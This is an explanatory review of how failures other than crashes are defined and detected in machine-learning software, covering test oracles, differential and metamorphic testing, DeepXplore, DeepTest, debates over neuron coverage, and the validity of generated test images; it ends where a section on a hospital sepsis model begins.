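# Failures beyond crashes in AI-enabled software: how wrong outputs, unsafe decisions and degraded quality are defined and detected

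## What counts as a failure when the software keeps running

A software failure is an event in which a program does not deliver the service it should. The most familiar kind is the crash. The operating system records that the program stopped, and anyone can tell that something went wrong without knowing what the program was for. Software that contains machine learning sometimes crashes too, but many of its failures happen while it keeps running. An image classifier puts a photograph in the wrong category, or a chatbot invents a refund rule, and the answer still arrives in the usual format. Somebody has to decide which of these behaviours count as failures and then find a way to detect them.

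Testers have achieved a lot by checking only for crashes. Fuzz testing, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and checks whether it crashes. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) calls "the program should not crash" the most common property that testers check in traditional software. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) reports that Meta used the same kind of check on its apps and servers, and adds that testing for more than crashes requires knowing what the software is intended to do as well as what it does. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that a crash check needs no description of the program and can run for weeks, but a program that produces wrong results without crashing may pass it every time.

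### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three words that people mix up in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, such as a coding mistake, a wrong setting or a broken chip.

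In a hypothetical car, a neural network lists the pedestrians in the camera's view. The images used to train it showed almost no people at night, and that gap in the data is the fault. The fault stays dormant through months of daytime driving because no input activates it. Then one night a person steps into the road and the network computes a low score for "pedestrian". The error is the software's resulting internal picture of the street, which has nobody in it. The network fails as a component when it passes on a list that omits the person.

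The network's failure is a fault in the car, but the car itself has not failed yet. Whether it does depends on the rest of the machine. A radar may detect the person, or the next image may produce a higher score. The failure reaches the people who depend on the car only if the car keeps driving towards the person. A wrong output of the learned component, taken alone, is a *model-level failure*. Many of these never become *system-level failures*, in which the whole product behaves wrongly in its surroundings.

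Engineers try to estimate with probabilities how many wrong outputs lead to a dangerous event. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an emergency braking system that relies on a neural network to detect a sign. The paper treats each image in which the network misses the sign as a random component failure with a constant probability. It enters that probability in a fault tree, a diagram for calculating how likely component failures are to cause a dangerous event. The result depends heavily on whether the misses are really random. If a network missed one image in ten, each independently of the last, it would miss three in a row once in a thousand times, but a network that never learned what the sign looks like in fog will miss all three in fog. The paper therefore takes consistent failure over a whole sequence of images as its worst case.

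In newer systems, an error can occur many steps before the failure it causes. *EMBERS* (2026) studied AI research systems, which break a question into smaller ones, search the web for each and then write an answer. It examined 384 runs that ended in a wrong answer and identified the earliest error from which each run never recovered. That error was in how the system broke up the question in 252 runs (about two thirds), in the search in 93 and in the final reasoning in 39. Checking only the final reasoning would have missed that error in about 90% of the runs.

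Fields use the words "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is how that mistake appears in the software. Avižienis and colleagues instead place the fault before the error. In both schemes, the failure comes last and is what a user encounters.

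Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what a system is meant to do, not by its *specification*. A specification is a statement, precise enough to check, of what a component must do. This choice matters a great deal for learned software. A system can follow its specification exactly and still fail its users. The fault then lies in the specification, and people may recognise the failure only from its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that failures "can be subjective and disputable".

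It also sorts failures by how they appear. In a *halt failure* the service stops, while in a *content failure* it continues but delivers wrong information. A failure is *signalled* if the system detects it and warns the user, and *unsignalled* otherwise. A misread medical scan is a content failure and is normally unsignalled. Adding a detector helps, but the detector can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure.

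### The oracle problem

A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour passes or fails. The operating system serves as the oracle for crashes, but someone has to supply one for almost every other kind of failure. The difficulty of doing so is called the oracle problem.

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* gives the classic account of programs whose output is hard to check. People often write a program because they do not know the answer, and some programs produce more output than anyone could check. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct) exists for it, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too hard in practice. Examples include a program that looks for the shortest route through five thousand towns and one that forecasts next year's rainfall, since nobody can check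 the forecast on the day it is made.

A tester can often manage without a full oracle. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only a partial one, which determines whether a given test should pass on a given version of the program. The paper also rejects the common assumption that each system has a single true oracle, known or not, because engineers and users may disagree about what the software should do. Like most testing research, however, it assumes agreement for the rest of its argument.

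The simplest substitute for a full oracle is a *label*, an expected answer attached to an input beforehand, such as a radiologist's diagnosis of a scan. Labels are expensive, sometimes wrong, and available only for some inputs. A recorded output from an earlier version of the software costs less and can reveal a *regression*, a drop in quality after a change. But as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* points out, it cannot reveal a fault that already existed when the recording was made.

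*Differential testing* does not require expected answers. The tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of failure. Weyuker had already suggested checking a program against a second one written independently by other people. The method has worked very well on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Kästner describes how a tool called CSmith found hundreds of bugs by giving the same random programs to different C compilers. The method suits learned models less well, though DeepXplore, a 2017 tool for testing image classifiers, relies on it. Models that learned from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which the comparison cannot detect. When two models disagree, the tester knows that at least one is wrong but not which.

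A *metamorphic relation* is a rule that links the outputs for two related inputs, so that a tester can check the pair without knowing either correct output. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names metamorphic relations and differential testing as the two most influential partial oracles. The textbook example is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin x. Suppose a program computes sines from x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, omitting the later terms of the series. It returns 0.9327 for x = 1.2 and 0.9516 for π − x, which is about 1.9416. The two results should be equal, so the tester can tell that the program is wrong without looking up the true value (0.9320). However, a program that made every sine one per cent too large would pass the check, because it would return 0.9414 both times.

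For learned models, the relations come from knowledge of the task. In Kästner's examples, a model that looks for cancer in a scan should give the same answer after someone slightly crops the edge of the scan, and a model that sets credit limits should never give a customer a lower limit because of a higher income. Kästner adds that testers seldom reject a model for a single violation. Instead, they use the oracle to measure how often violations occur.

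*Written rules*, such as a traffic law or an airline's refund terms, can also serve as an oracle. Avižienis and colleagues treat a security policy as a partial specification, so breaking it counts as a security failure. They add that when a system breaks a policy, the problem may be that the policy poorly describes what people wanted. Rules also don't cover cases that their writers never thought of.

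Outputs with no single right answer, such as summaries and picture captions, have to be judged. People can rate them, but they are slow and must repeat the work for every new version. Developers therefore often use a *model judge*, a language model that serves as the oracle for another system's output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of this work, sorts oracles by where their verdicts get their authority. It finds seven sources, only one of which requires a specification. The review also separates models that apply a written description of the intended behaviour from models that apply an unwritten standard, which exists only in their internal numbers. Model judges make errors, and verdicts based on an unwritten standard are harder to contest because nobody can read it.

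Other kinds of oracle also make mistakes. *TinyMonOS* (2026) reports on an operating system written entirely by AI, with automatic tests to tell the AI agent whether its code worked. Twelve of the project's defects were in the tests. One test wrote numbers into a table and read them back using the same wrong formula for the position, so the two mistakes cancelled out and the test kept passing on broken code. *TinyMonOS* describes a false pass as the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it.

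### Why a learned component rarely has a specification

A tester can derive the oracle from a specification if there is one. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, compare a program that computes income tax with one that writes captions for photographs. Tax law determines the right result for every valid return, and nobody would accept a tax program that was right for 98 per cent of its users. For captions, developers have only examples of good ones, and people who rate the same caption may disagree. Developers use machine learning for captioning because they cannot write down the rules, which they might otherwise have programmed directly.

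Without a specification, it is also hard to tell which part of a system is at fault. Kästner, Kang and Apel take an example from a 2017 study by Besmira Nushi and co-authors, in which a captioning system used three models. The first listed the objects in a picture, the second wrote 500 candidate sentences about them, and the third chose the best match. For a picture with no blender in it, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first model had listed a blender with low confidence, the second had written an odd sentence about it, and the third had picked that sentence over 499 others. Each model could have done better, but there was no specification to establish which one should have. Repairing one part did not reliably help. When the researchers corrected the list of objects for another picture, the new caption was worse and added a person.

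Kästner and colleagues say the contrast with ordinary software is one of degree. Most software has only informal specifications, or none written down, but its developers could in principle write one and use it to settle an argument. For a question such as "does this scan show cancer?", the best anyone can offer is the general goal and many examples.

Teams often define the requirements for learned systems late. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field still lacks a systematic way to work out these requirements, and proposes using failures to do so. The team looks at what went wrong and considers what it could have required instead. This is sensible, but it means some behaviour counts as a failure only in retrospect.

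### Whether a wrong prediction is a bug

Kästner advises developers to stop using the term "model bug". A tax program that gets one valid return wrong has a bug, even if its owner decides not to fix it. But nobody should reject a model just because it gets one scan wrong, since occasional mistakes are expected. Developers need to find out whether the model, mistakes included, fits its use. Ten per cent accuracy may be good enough in drug discovery, where chemists are willing to sift through false leads, while 99 per cent could be far too low for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Running the scan again will usually repeat the mistake, because most learned models always give the same output for the same input.

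Much of the research on testing counts every misprediction by a classifier as a bug. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey whose definitions later work adopted, defines a bug more broadly, as any imperfection that creates a mismatch between "the existing and the required conditions". Those conditions can include many kinds of requirement, such as privacy. But Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues observe in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) that, for classifiers, the definition amounts to any input on which the prediction differs from the label. A testing tool then looks better the more mispredictions it finds.

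This way of counting is automatic, takes little effort and applies the same standard to every tool in a comparison. It also gives developers specific cases to debug, which an average does not provide. Averages can hide failures as well. Kästner imagines a screening programme in which one patient in 2,000 has cancer. A model that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every patient who is ill.

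Ghamizi and colleagues keep the word "bug" but object to treating discovery as the whole aim. They argue that a model's bugs are tolerable as long as their share stays within agreed statistical bounds. Any input that a model gets wrong is surrounded by many almost identical inputs that it also gets wrong, so a thousand discoveries may all reflect the same weakness. Developers repair a model mostly by retraining it on more data, so finding a wrong prediction is useful only if it helps improve the model. They analysed 30 testing papers from leading software engineering venues and found that 21 did not improve the model in any of the respects they considered.

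The 2004 vocabulary can describe both positions. A misprediction is a content failure of the component. Avižienis and colleagues also define a *dependability failure*, which occurs when a system's failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. In these terms, Kästner's complaint is that testers mistake a content failure for a dependability failure. The complaint seems right, provided that someone specifies in advance what failure rate is acceptable and for which inputs. Otherwise, "some errors are expected" can excuse any error. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, also says that their failures are not bugs in the classical sense. But it does not count a system as reliable if it passes only 70 per cent of its evaluation runs, even though most single runs look fine.

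### Four definitions of failure

People who argue about whether an AI system failed are often using different definitions of failure. The narrowest definition is a *wrong output*, which means the component's answer differs from the correct one. To apply this definition, a tester needs the correct answer or a stand-in such as a label.

A failure can also be a *broken requirement*, where the system does something that its specification, the law or a written policy forbids, or fails to do something that one of them requires. To detect this, a tester needs the rule and a record of what the system did. The tester doesn't need to know the best course of action, but can't use this definition to judge behavior that no rule covers.

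Researchers in planning and robotics often have neither a correct answer nor a rule to judge a system's decision against. They can still count the decision as a failure if another action available in the same situation would have led to a better result. To do so, they need an agreed measure of "better", such as travel time or cost, and evidence that the system could have taken the other action.

The definition of failure that matters most to the public is *harm*, meaning that someone gets hurt or loses money or something else of value. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when it is orders of magnitude larger.

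Suppose a plastic bag blows across a road and an automated car's detector reports it as a rock. The car's specification requires it to stop for anything the detector reports as solid, so it brakes smoothly, waits half a minute until the bag has gone, and drives on. The output was wrong, but the car violated no requirement and harmed nobody. Stopping was a worse choice than driving on, which would have been harmless. Now suppose a truck is following closely, and its driver does not brake in time and is injured. The car has behaved exactly as before, but now someone has been harmed. If the object had been a rock, the output would have been correct, the requirement met and stopping perhaps the best choice, but the truck driver would still have been injured.

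## Image classifiers tested by disagreement

Developers usually test an image classifier by counting how often its answers match the labels on photographs kept out of training. People have to supply those labels, and a random sample seldom includes the rare situations in which a self-driving car or a malware scanner goes wrong. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tried to solve both problems with ideas from ordinary software testing. Their tool, also called DeepXplore, needed no labels for its test inputs and made unusual cases by altering ordinary ones. Many later tools borrowed from it, and it was also the starting point for much of the later criticism of the field.

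### Failure as disagreement

DeepXplore applies differential testing to neural networks. It starts with two or more networks built for the same task and a picture they all classify the same way. It then alters the picture until one network gives a different answer from the rest. Pei and colleagues count the altered picture as a sign of failure. In their opening example, a driving network correctly steers left in one picture of a road but steers right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker copy.

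A search that aims only for disagreement could find the same weakness repeatedly, so Pei and colleagues added a second target, which they called *neuron coverage*. A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. In the paper's toy network, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. A second picture raises that figure only if it activates at least one of the other three.

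The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. A bug in a line that never runs stays hidden. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because the same few lines of code process every picture and the behaviour depends on numbers learned in training. In the paper's experiments, ten random inputs ran all the code of every network but never activated more than 34% of the neurons.

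### How the search alters a picture

The tool picks one network at random, network *j*, and tries to make it disagree with the others. Let x be the picture and c the class that all the networks chose at the start. F_k(x)[c] is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that network *k* assigns to that class, and f_n(x) is the output of some neuron *n* that no test has yet activated. DeepXplore tries to make this total as large as possible:

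(sum of F_k(x)[c] over every network except *j*) − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

The sum in brackets is large when the other networks remain confident in the original class. The next term subtracts network *j*'s confidence in that class, and λ₁ sets how much lowering it matters compared with keeping the other networks confident. The last term increases when the picture activates the unused neuron, and λ₂ is its weight. Pei and colleagues mostly set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1 for the image tasks.

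DeepXplore increases the total by gradient ascent. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the total would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same calculus to adjust a network, but DeepXplore leaves the networks unchanged and adjusts the picture, adding a multiple of the gradient at each step. It then runs all the networks again. If network *j* now gives a different answer, the tool saves the picture and moves on to the next one.

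The tool restricts the changes because an unrestricted search would produce pictures that no camera could take. Under the lighting rule, it averages the slopes and makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. Other rules let it cover part of the picture with a small rectangle or scatter tiny black patches like dirt on a lens. When it tests detectors of malicious Android apps, it may only add entries to the file in which an app declares its features and permissions, leaving the app's code unchanged.

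Suppose that networks A, B and C all label a handwritten digit as "5", with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The tool picks C, and the unused neuron outputs 0.1. The total is 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.80 + 0.01 = 0.96. The average slope is negative, so the tool darkens the image. After a few steps, the confidences in "5" are 0.80 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.35 for C, and the neuron outputs 0.6. The total has risen to 0.80 + 0.70 − 0.35 + 0.06 = 1.21. C now labels the image "6", with a confidence of 0.55, and the tool records a failure without needing the correct label.

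If a person looks at the darkened picture and sees an obvious 5, C is wrong and the test has found a real error. But the writer may have meant a 6 and closed the loop badly, in which case A and B were wrong from the start and C's new answer is correct. The picture may also be so dark that nobody can read it, and then no answer is correct. If all three networks had switched to "6" together, the tool would have recorded nothing, even if the picture clearly showed a 5.

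### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), general photographs (ImageNet), frames from a car's camera, PDF files and Android apps. The fifteen networks had 132,057 neurons in total. Starting from 2,000 random inputs, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network, with the full 2,000 for all three Android detectors. On average it found a disagreement within a second on a laptop.

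The tool's inputs also covered about 34% more neurons than random test inputs, and about 33% more than *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. When Pei and colleagues added 100 of the tool's pictures to the training data for digits, accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial pictures. They labelled the new pictures by the networks' majority vote. This avoids manual labelling, but when the majority is wrong, retraining trains the one network that was right to make the same mistake.

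The evidence for neuron coverage itself was weaker. In one run on handwritten digits, turning on the coverage term raised coverage only from 69.4% to 70.6% and reduced disagreements from 871 to 776. The average distance between the altered pictures and their originals rose from 238 to 283, which Pei and colleagues treat as greater diversity. However, the tool could change only the lighting in this experiment, so a greater distance means just a brighter or darker picture, which need not reveal a different weakness. Pei and colleagues warn that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of test quality, but many later comparisons of testing tools used it anyway.

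### A steering angle in rain and fog

Differential testing needs a second network. In *DeepTest*, which shares two of its four authors with *DeepXplore*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) found a way to test one network alone. They altered camera pictures of a road by adding rain or fog with image-editing filters, changing the brightness, blurring the picture or rotating it slightly. A car should steer much the same way along a road whether or not it is raining. That expectation served as a metamorphic relation, so the test did not seem to require a detailed description of good driving.

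Tian and colleagues applied the method to three networks that had done well in a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company. The networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, predict a steering angle from camera pictures. A car can safely steer at slightly different angles, so requiring exactly the same angle before and after the change would have produced many false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore had to decide how much difference to allow.

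Their rule compares the network's steering angle on the altered picture with the angle a human driver chose on the original road. The squared difference may be at most λ times the network's average squared error on the unaltered pictures. The tester chooses λ, and most of the reported results use λ = 5. The paper scales angles from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. Chauffeur's average squared error was 0.06, so with λ = 5 the rule allows a squared difference of 0.30, which is a difference of about 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees.

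This tolerance depends on the network's own average squared error, so a worse network gets an easier test. Rambo, with an error of 0.05, could be 12.5 degrees off and still pass, while Epoch, at 0.10, could be almost 18 degrees off. The rule also never compares the network's two answers with each other. Rain could swing the steering from 10 degrees left of the human driver's angle to 10 degrees right of it, and all three networks would pass. A network that was already far off in dry weather would fail even if the rain changed nothing. The rule also relies on a label, the human driver's angle, although Tian and colleagues present it as a metamorphic relation.

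The number of failures depended heavily on λ. As λ rose from 1 to 10, failures in rain fell from 6,133 to 63, and failures in fog from 9,018 to 2,801. At λ = 5 the tool reported 6,339 failures, of which 4,112 came from one network, Rambo, in fog. Tian and colleagues judged 130 of the 6,339 to be false alarms, about 2%, though they call this check subjective and approximate. The low rate suggests that most reported failures were real, but the check could not reveal dangerous steering angles that fell within the tolerance. They chose λ to balance false alarms against misses, rather than deriving it from how far a car can stray before it leaves its lane. That distance depends on speed, the width of the road and the network's output for the next image. Researchers later studied lane departures by driving whole simulated cars.

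Retraining Epoch with the altered rainy and foggy pictures reduced its average squared error on new foggy pictures from 0.18 to 0.10, and on new rainy ones from 0.13 to 0.07. It also did slightly better on the unaltered pictures.

### When agreement and disagreement mislead

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that DeepXplore cannot detect a mistake shared by all the networks it compares. They consider this a small problem in practice because people usually build and train networks independently. But their own test networks were not very independent. The three digit classifiers were different sizes of one design, LeNet, trained on the same 60,000 pictures. The three driving networks were variants of a single Nvidia design trained on the same recordings.

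In another experiment, the researchers trained near-copies of a digit classifier and counted how many steps the search needed to make each copy disagree with the original. When the training sets differed by 10,000 pictures, the average was 257 steps. With a difference of 100 pictures it was 616, and with a difference of one picture the search stopped after 1,000 steps without finding a disagreement. Near-copies share almost all their mistakes, so a classifier tested against its own near-copy would seem to have hardly any. The number of failures that differential testing finds therefore depends partly on which other networks the tester chose.

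Disagreement between networks can also mislead, because some pictures have no clear answer. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, showed altered pictures of house numbers to pairs of people. The two people disagreed about whether a picture still showed a recognisable number in 24 to 32% of cases, depending on the tool that made the pictures. When people cannot agree on what a picture shows, two networks that give different answers may both be behaving reasonably. A well-designed classifier might report low confidence then, but a test that compares only the networks' top answers does not take that into account.

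### Neuron coverage and its critics

Neuron coverage caught on quickly. DeepTest used it to choose combinations of changes, keeping those that activated new neurons, and raised coverage of one part of Chauffeur from 46% to 88%. To justify using coverage, Tian and colleagues checked whether it varied with the steering angle. The correlation was strong for Epoch (0.78) but weak for Chauffeur (−0.10) and Rambo (−0.11), and all three correlations were statistically significant. They concluded that coverage was a good guide to the variety of a network's behaviour, although the weak correlations for Chauffeur and Rambo give that conclusion only limited support.

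Critics soon objected that high coverage was too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and reports further failures found after coverage reached 100%. Coverage also depends on the threshold and the network. In the *DeepXplore* experiments with a threshold of 0.75, the full set of 10,000 test digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons, depending on the network. The full set of test PDFs covered every neuron in the PDF scanners, so a tester who reached 100% on them would have learned very little about whether they worked.

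A more serious problem is that coverage counts each neuron separately. *DeepXplore* explains the need for coverage with an imaginary network that has one neuron for noses and one for the colour red. The network mistakes a clown for a car because the clown's red nose activates both neurons, a combination that ordinary test pictures almost never produce. But a picture of a pale face and a picture of a red car would together achieve full coverage of the two neurons without testing the combination that causes the error.

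Researchers proposed finer measures, such as DeepGauge, which divides the range of values that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this did not solve the problem, because adversarial examples turned up throughout the finely divided space while natural pictures were sparse in it. The paper suggests that earlier tools had found failures mainly by searching for adversarial examples, and that high coverage contributed little. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title, where robustness means that a network keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly.

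In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that generating tests to increase neuron coverage seemed to make the tests worse. The tests detected fewer defects, the pictures looked less natural, and the networks' answers were more heavily skewed towards certain classes. The researchers recommended that test generators aim directly for defects, natural-looking inputs and a balanced spread of answers.

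Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided tests with adversarial examples found by following gradients, and compared the results of retraining on each. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated their work and confirmed that coverage-guided methods were less effective than gradient-based ones. But it found that retraining on gradient-based adversarial examples did not repair the failures that coverage-guided tests had exposed. Coverage-guided tools may therefore find some weaknesses that other tools miss, even if the coverage figure is a bad measure of how well a network has been tested.

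*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes a more modest case for coverage. It presents a tool that reports several coverage measures together, to help developers judge whether their tests are adequate and inspect what happens inside the network. The criticism doesn't rule out using coverage for inspection, but using it to judge adequacy is harder to defend because that requires coverage to track faults.

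The argument continues. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still relies on a comparison with ordinary programs, where running more statements makes finding a problem more likely. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a newer layer-by-layer measure that accounts for the distribution of the data.

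### Whether people recognise the test pictures

A tool that alters pictures may produce some that the classifier was never meant to handle. Ordinary programs often check for unsuitable inputs, so a function that computes square roots can reject a negative number. An animal classifier has no such check and will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign one of the task's labels. The input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered picture of a dog may look very strange and still be recognisable as a dog.

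Even when the altered picture is valid, these tools can report false failures, because they still use the original label as the correct answer. If a tool alters a 5 until people read it as a 1, a classifier that outputs "1" is right, but the tool will report a failure because the original label was "5".

Riccio and Tonella compared five generators of test images. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations create new pictures by altering numbers inside a generative network, which has learned to produce pictures from short lists of numbers. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing made of curves, moves the curves and converts the result back into pixels. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to look for wrong answers from a single classifier, so their results cover how it alters pictures but do not directly measure its disagreement test.

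Each generator produced 100 misclassified pictures of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), always aiming for a 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet pictures, always aiming for pizza. Riccio and Tonella then recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people judged each picture. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or answered that the picture did not show one. For ImageNet, they chose the expected class, the class the classifier had given, another real object or no real object. Each survey included one very easy picture to catch inattentive participants.

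The first figure in each cell of the table is the percentage of pictures that people recognised as valid, excluding pictures on which the two people disagreed. The second is the percentage of valid pictures that kept their original label.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
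| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

DLFuzz makes very slight changes, and people recognised nearly all its pictures. DeepXplore's lighting changes were sometimes so strong that the picture became almost completely white or black. The generative tools had a different weakness, which was that they could change the digit itself. Sinvad's house numbers looked convincing, but they were usually no longer a 5. Of its 100 reported failures on house numbers, the two people agreed about validity for 74 and recognised 67, of which only about six were still a 5. A developer who trusted the original count would have greatly overestimated the classifier's confirmed failures. Averaged over the five generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

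Asking people about every picture is slow, so the study also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures from the classifier's training data. The network rebuilds familiar kinds of picture well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator rejects a picture if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. DAIV sets the limit by comparing ordinary pictures with a collection of unrelated ones, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier. SelfOracle sets it using only ordinary pictures and a chosen rate of false alarms.

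The validators matched people's judgements 78% of the time overall, which the paper calls a good match, but they did poorly on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. People agreed that 75 of these pictures were valid and 18 were not. Both validators accepted all 18 invalid pictures, while DAIV rejected 65 of the valid ones and SelfOracle rejected 60. The original digits all have a plain black background. DeepXplore often lightened it, which affected the validators' judgements but not people's. On ImageNet, both validators matched people's judgements 87% of the time, but only because they accepted every picture and most were valid. They accepted Sinvad's incoherent patchworks because the textures were familiar.

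These validators measure whether a picture resembles the training data. Neither checks whether a person can tell what the picture shows or whether its label is still correct.

### Test pictures from newer generative models

A better generative model might avoid some of these problems. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds. Earlier testing tools had used two of them: variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild pictures, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make pictures that another cannot tell from real ones. The third was a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, which starts with noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description.

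To make the comparison fair, all three used the same search. It starts from the list of numbers behind a picture that the classifier gets right and makes 25 random variations. It scores each one by the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class, so a score below zero means the classifier has given a wrong answer. The search keeps the lowest-scoring variations, then combines and alters them to make the next group, for up to 250 rounds. The researchers started from 100 pictures for each task, dropping any that the classifier already got wrong, and tried both small and large changes. Then 364 people judged the results, again in pairs.

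On house numbers with large changes, the diffusion model produced the most misclassifications but ranked last once people checked the pictures. It produced 95, compared with 83 for the GAN and 66 for the autoencoder. Both human judges recognised only 22 of the diffusion model's pictures as house numbers, and only 4 of those kept their label. The GAN had 15 pictures that passed both checks, and the autoencoder had 8.

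The diffusion model did much better on more varied pictures. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles, 37 of its 87 misclassified pictures passed both checks when the changes were large, against 5 of 69 for the GAN. For pictures of pizza, 63 of 73 passed, and for teddy bears, 46 of 87. Larger changes did not consistently make the pictures less recognisable, perhaps because the search kept the altered numbers within the range seen in training and the GAN and diffusion model also received the intended class. However, the diffusion model was much slower, taking between one and two seconds to make a picture, while the others took at most about a fiftieth of a second.

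### Errors in the labels

All of these studies assume that the original pictures have correct labels. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, point out that people make mistakes when they label data by hand. If a label is wrong, a classifier fails the test for giving the right answer and passes if it has learned the same mistake.

Wrong labels matter more as classifiers improve, because they can account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes. The best digit classifier in the *DeepXplore* experiments matched the labels on 98.96% of 10,000 test pictures, which left 104 apparent mistakes. If 26 of those 104 pictures were mislabeled and the classifier had read them correctly, a quarter of its apparent mistakes would be right answers. For a classifier with 3,000 apparent mistakes, the same 26 pictures would make up less than 1%.

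Some of the original house-number pictures include a neighbouring digit, so a person may reasonably name a digit other than the one in the label. This may help explain a strange result in the study by Riccio and Tonella. DLFuzz changes pictures only slightly, yet people thought that half of its valid house numbers no longer showed a 5. Some of those pictures may have been hard to read as a 5 before DLFuzz changed them. The study did not ask people to label the originals, so readers cannot tell from its figures how much of the disagreement came from DLFuzz's changes and how much from doubtful labels in the dataset.

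Disagreement between networks can sometimes expose wrong labels in training data. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on the normal MNIST data and another on a copy in which they had relabelled 30% of the 9s as 1s. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first classifier labelled as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to these. This identified 95.6% of the wrong labels. However, they had planted only one kind of error and had a clean copy of the data for comparison. Developers who suspect the labels in a real dataset usually have no clean copy, and two classifiers trained on the same wrong labels may agree.

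## A hospital sepsis alarm that missed most cases

When a classifier reads a clear 5 as a 6, anyone can see the mistake in the picture. A program that predicts illness is harder to prove wrong. If it puts a patient's risk at 5% and the patient falls ill, the prediction may still have been sound, because one in twenty such patients should fall ill. Only a record of many patients can show whether the program works, so its failure is defined as a rate, such as the share of ill patients it misses.

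Hospitals encountered this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but the early signs are vague. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies values from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. One of those values is whether the patient has received antibiotics. The software recalculates the score several times an hour and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has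 chosen.

### A thousand hospital stays

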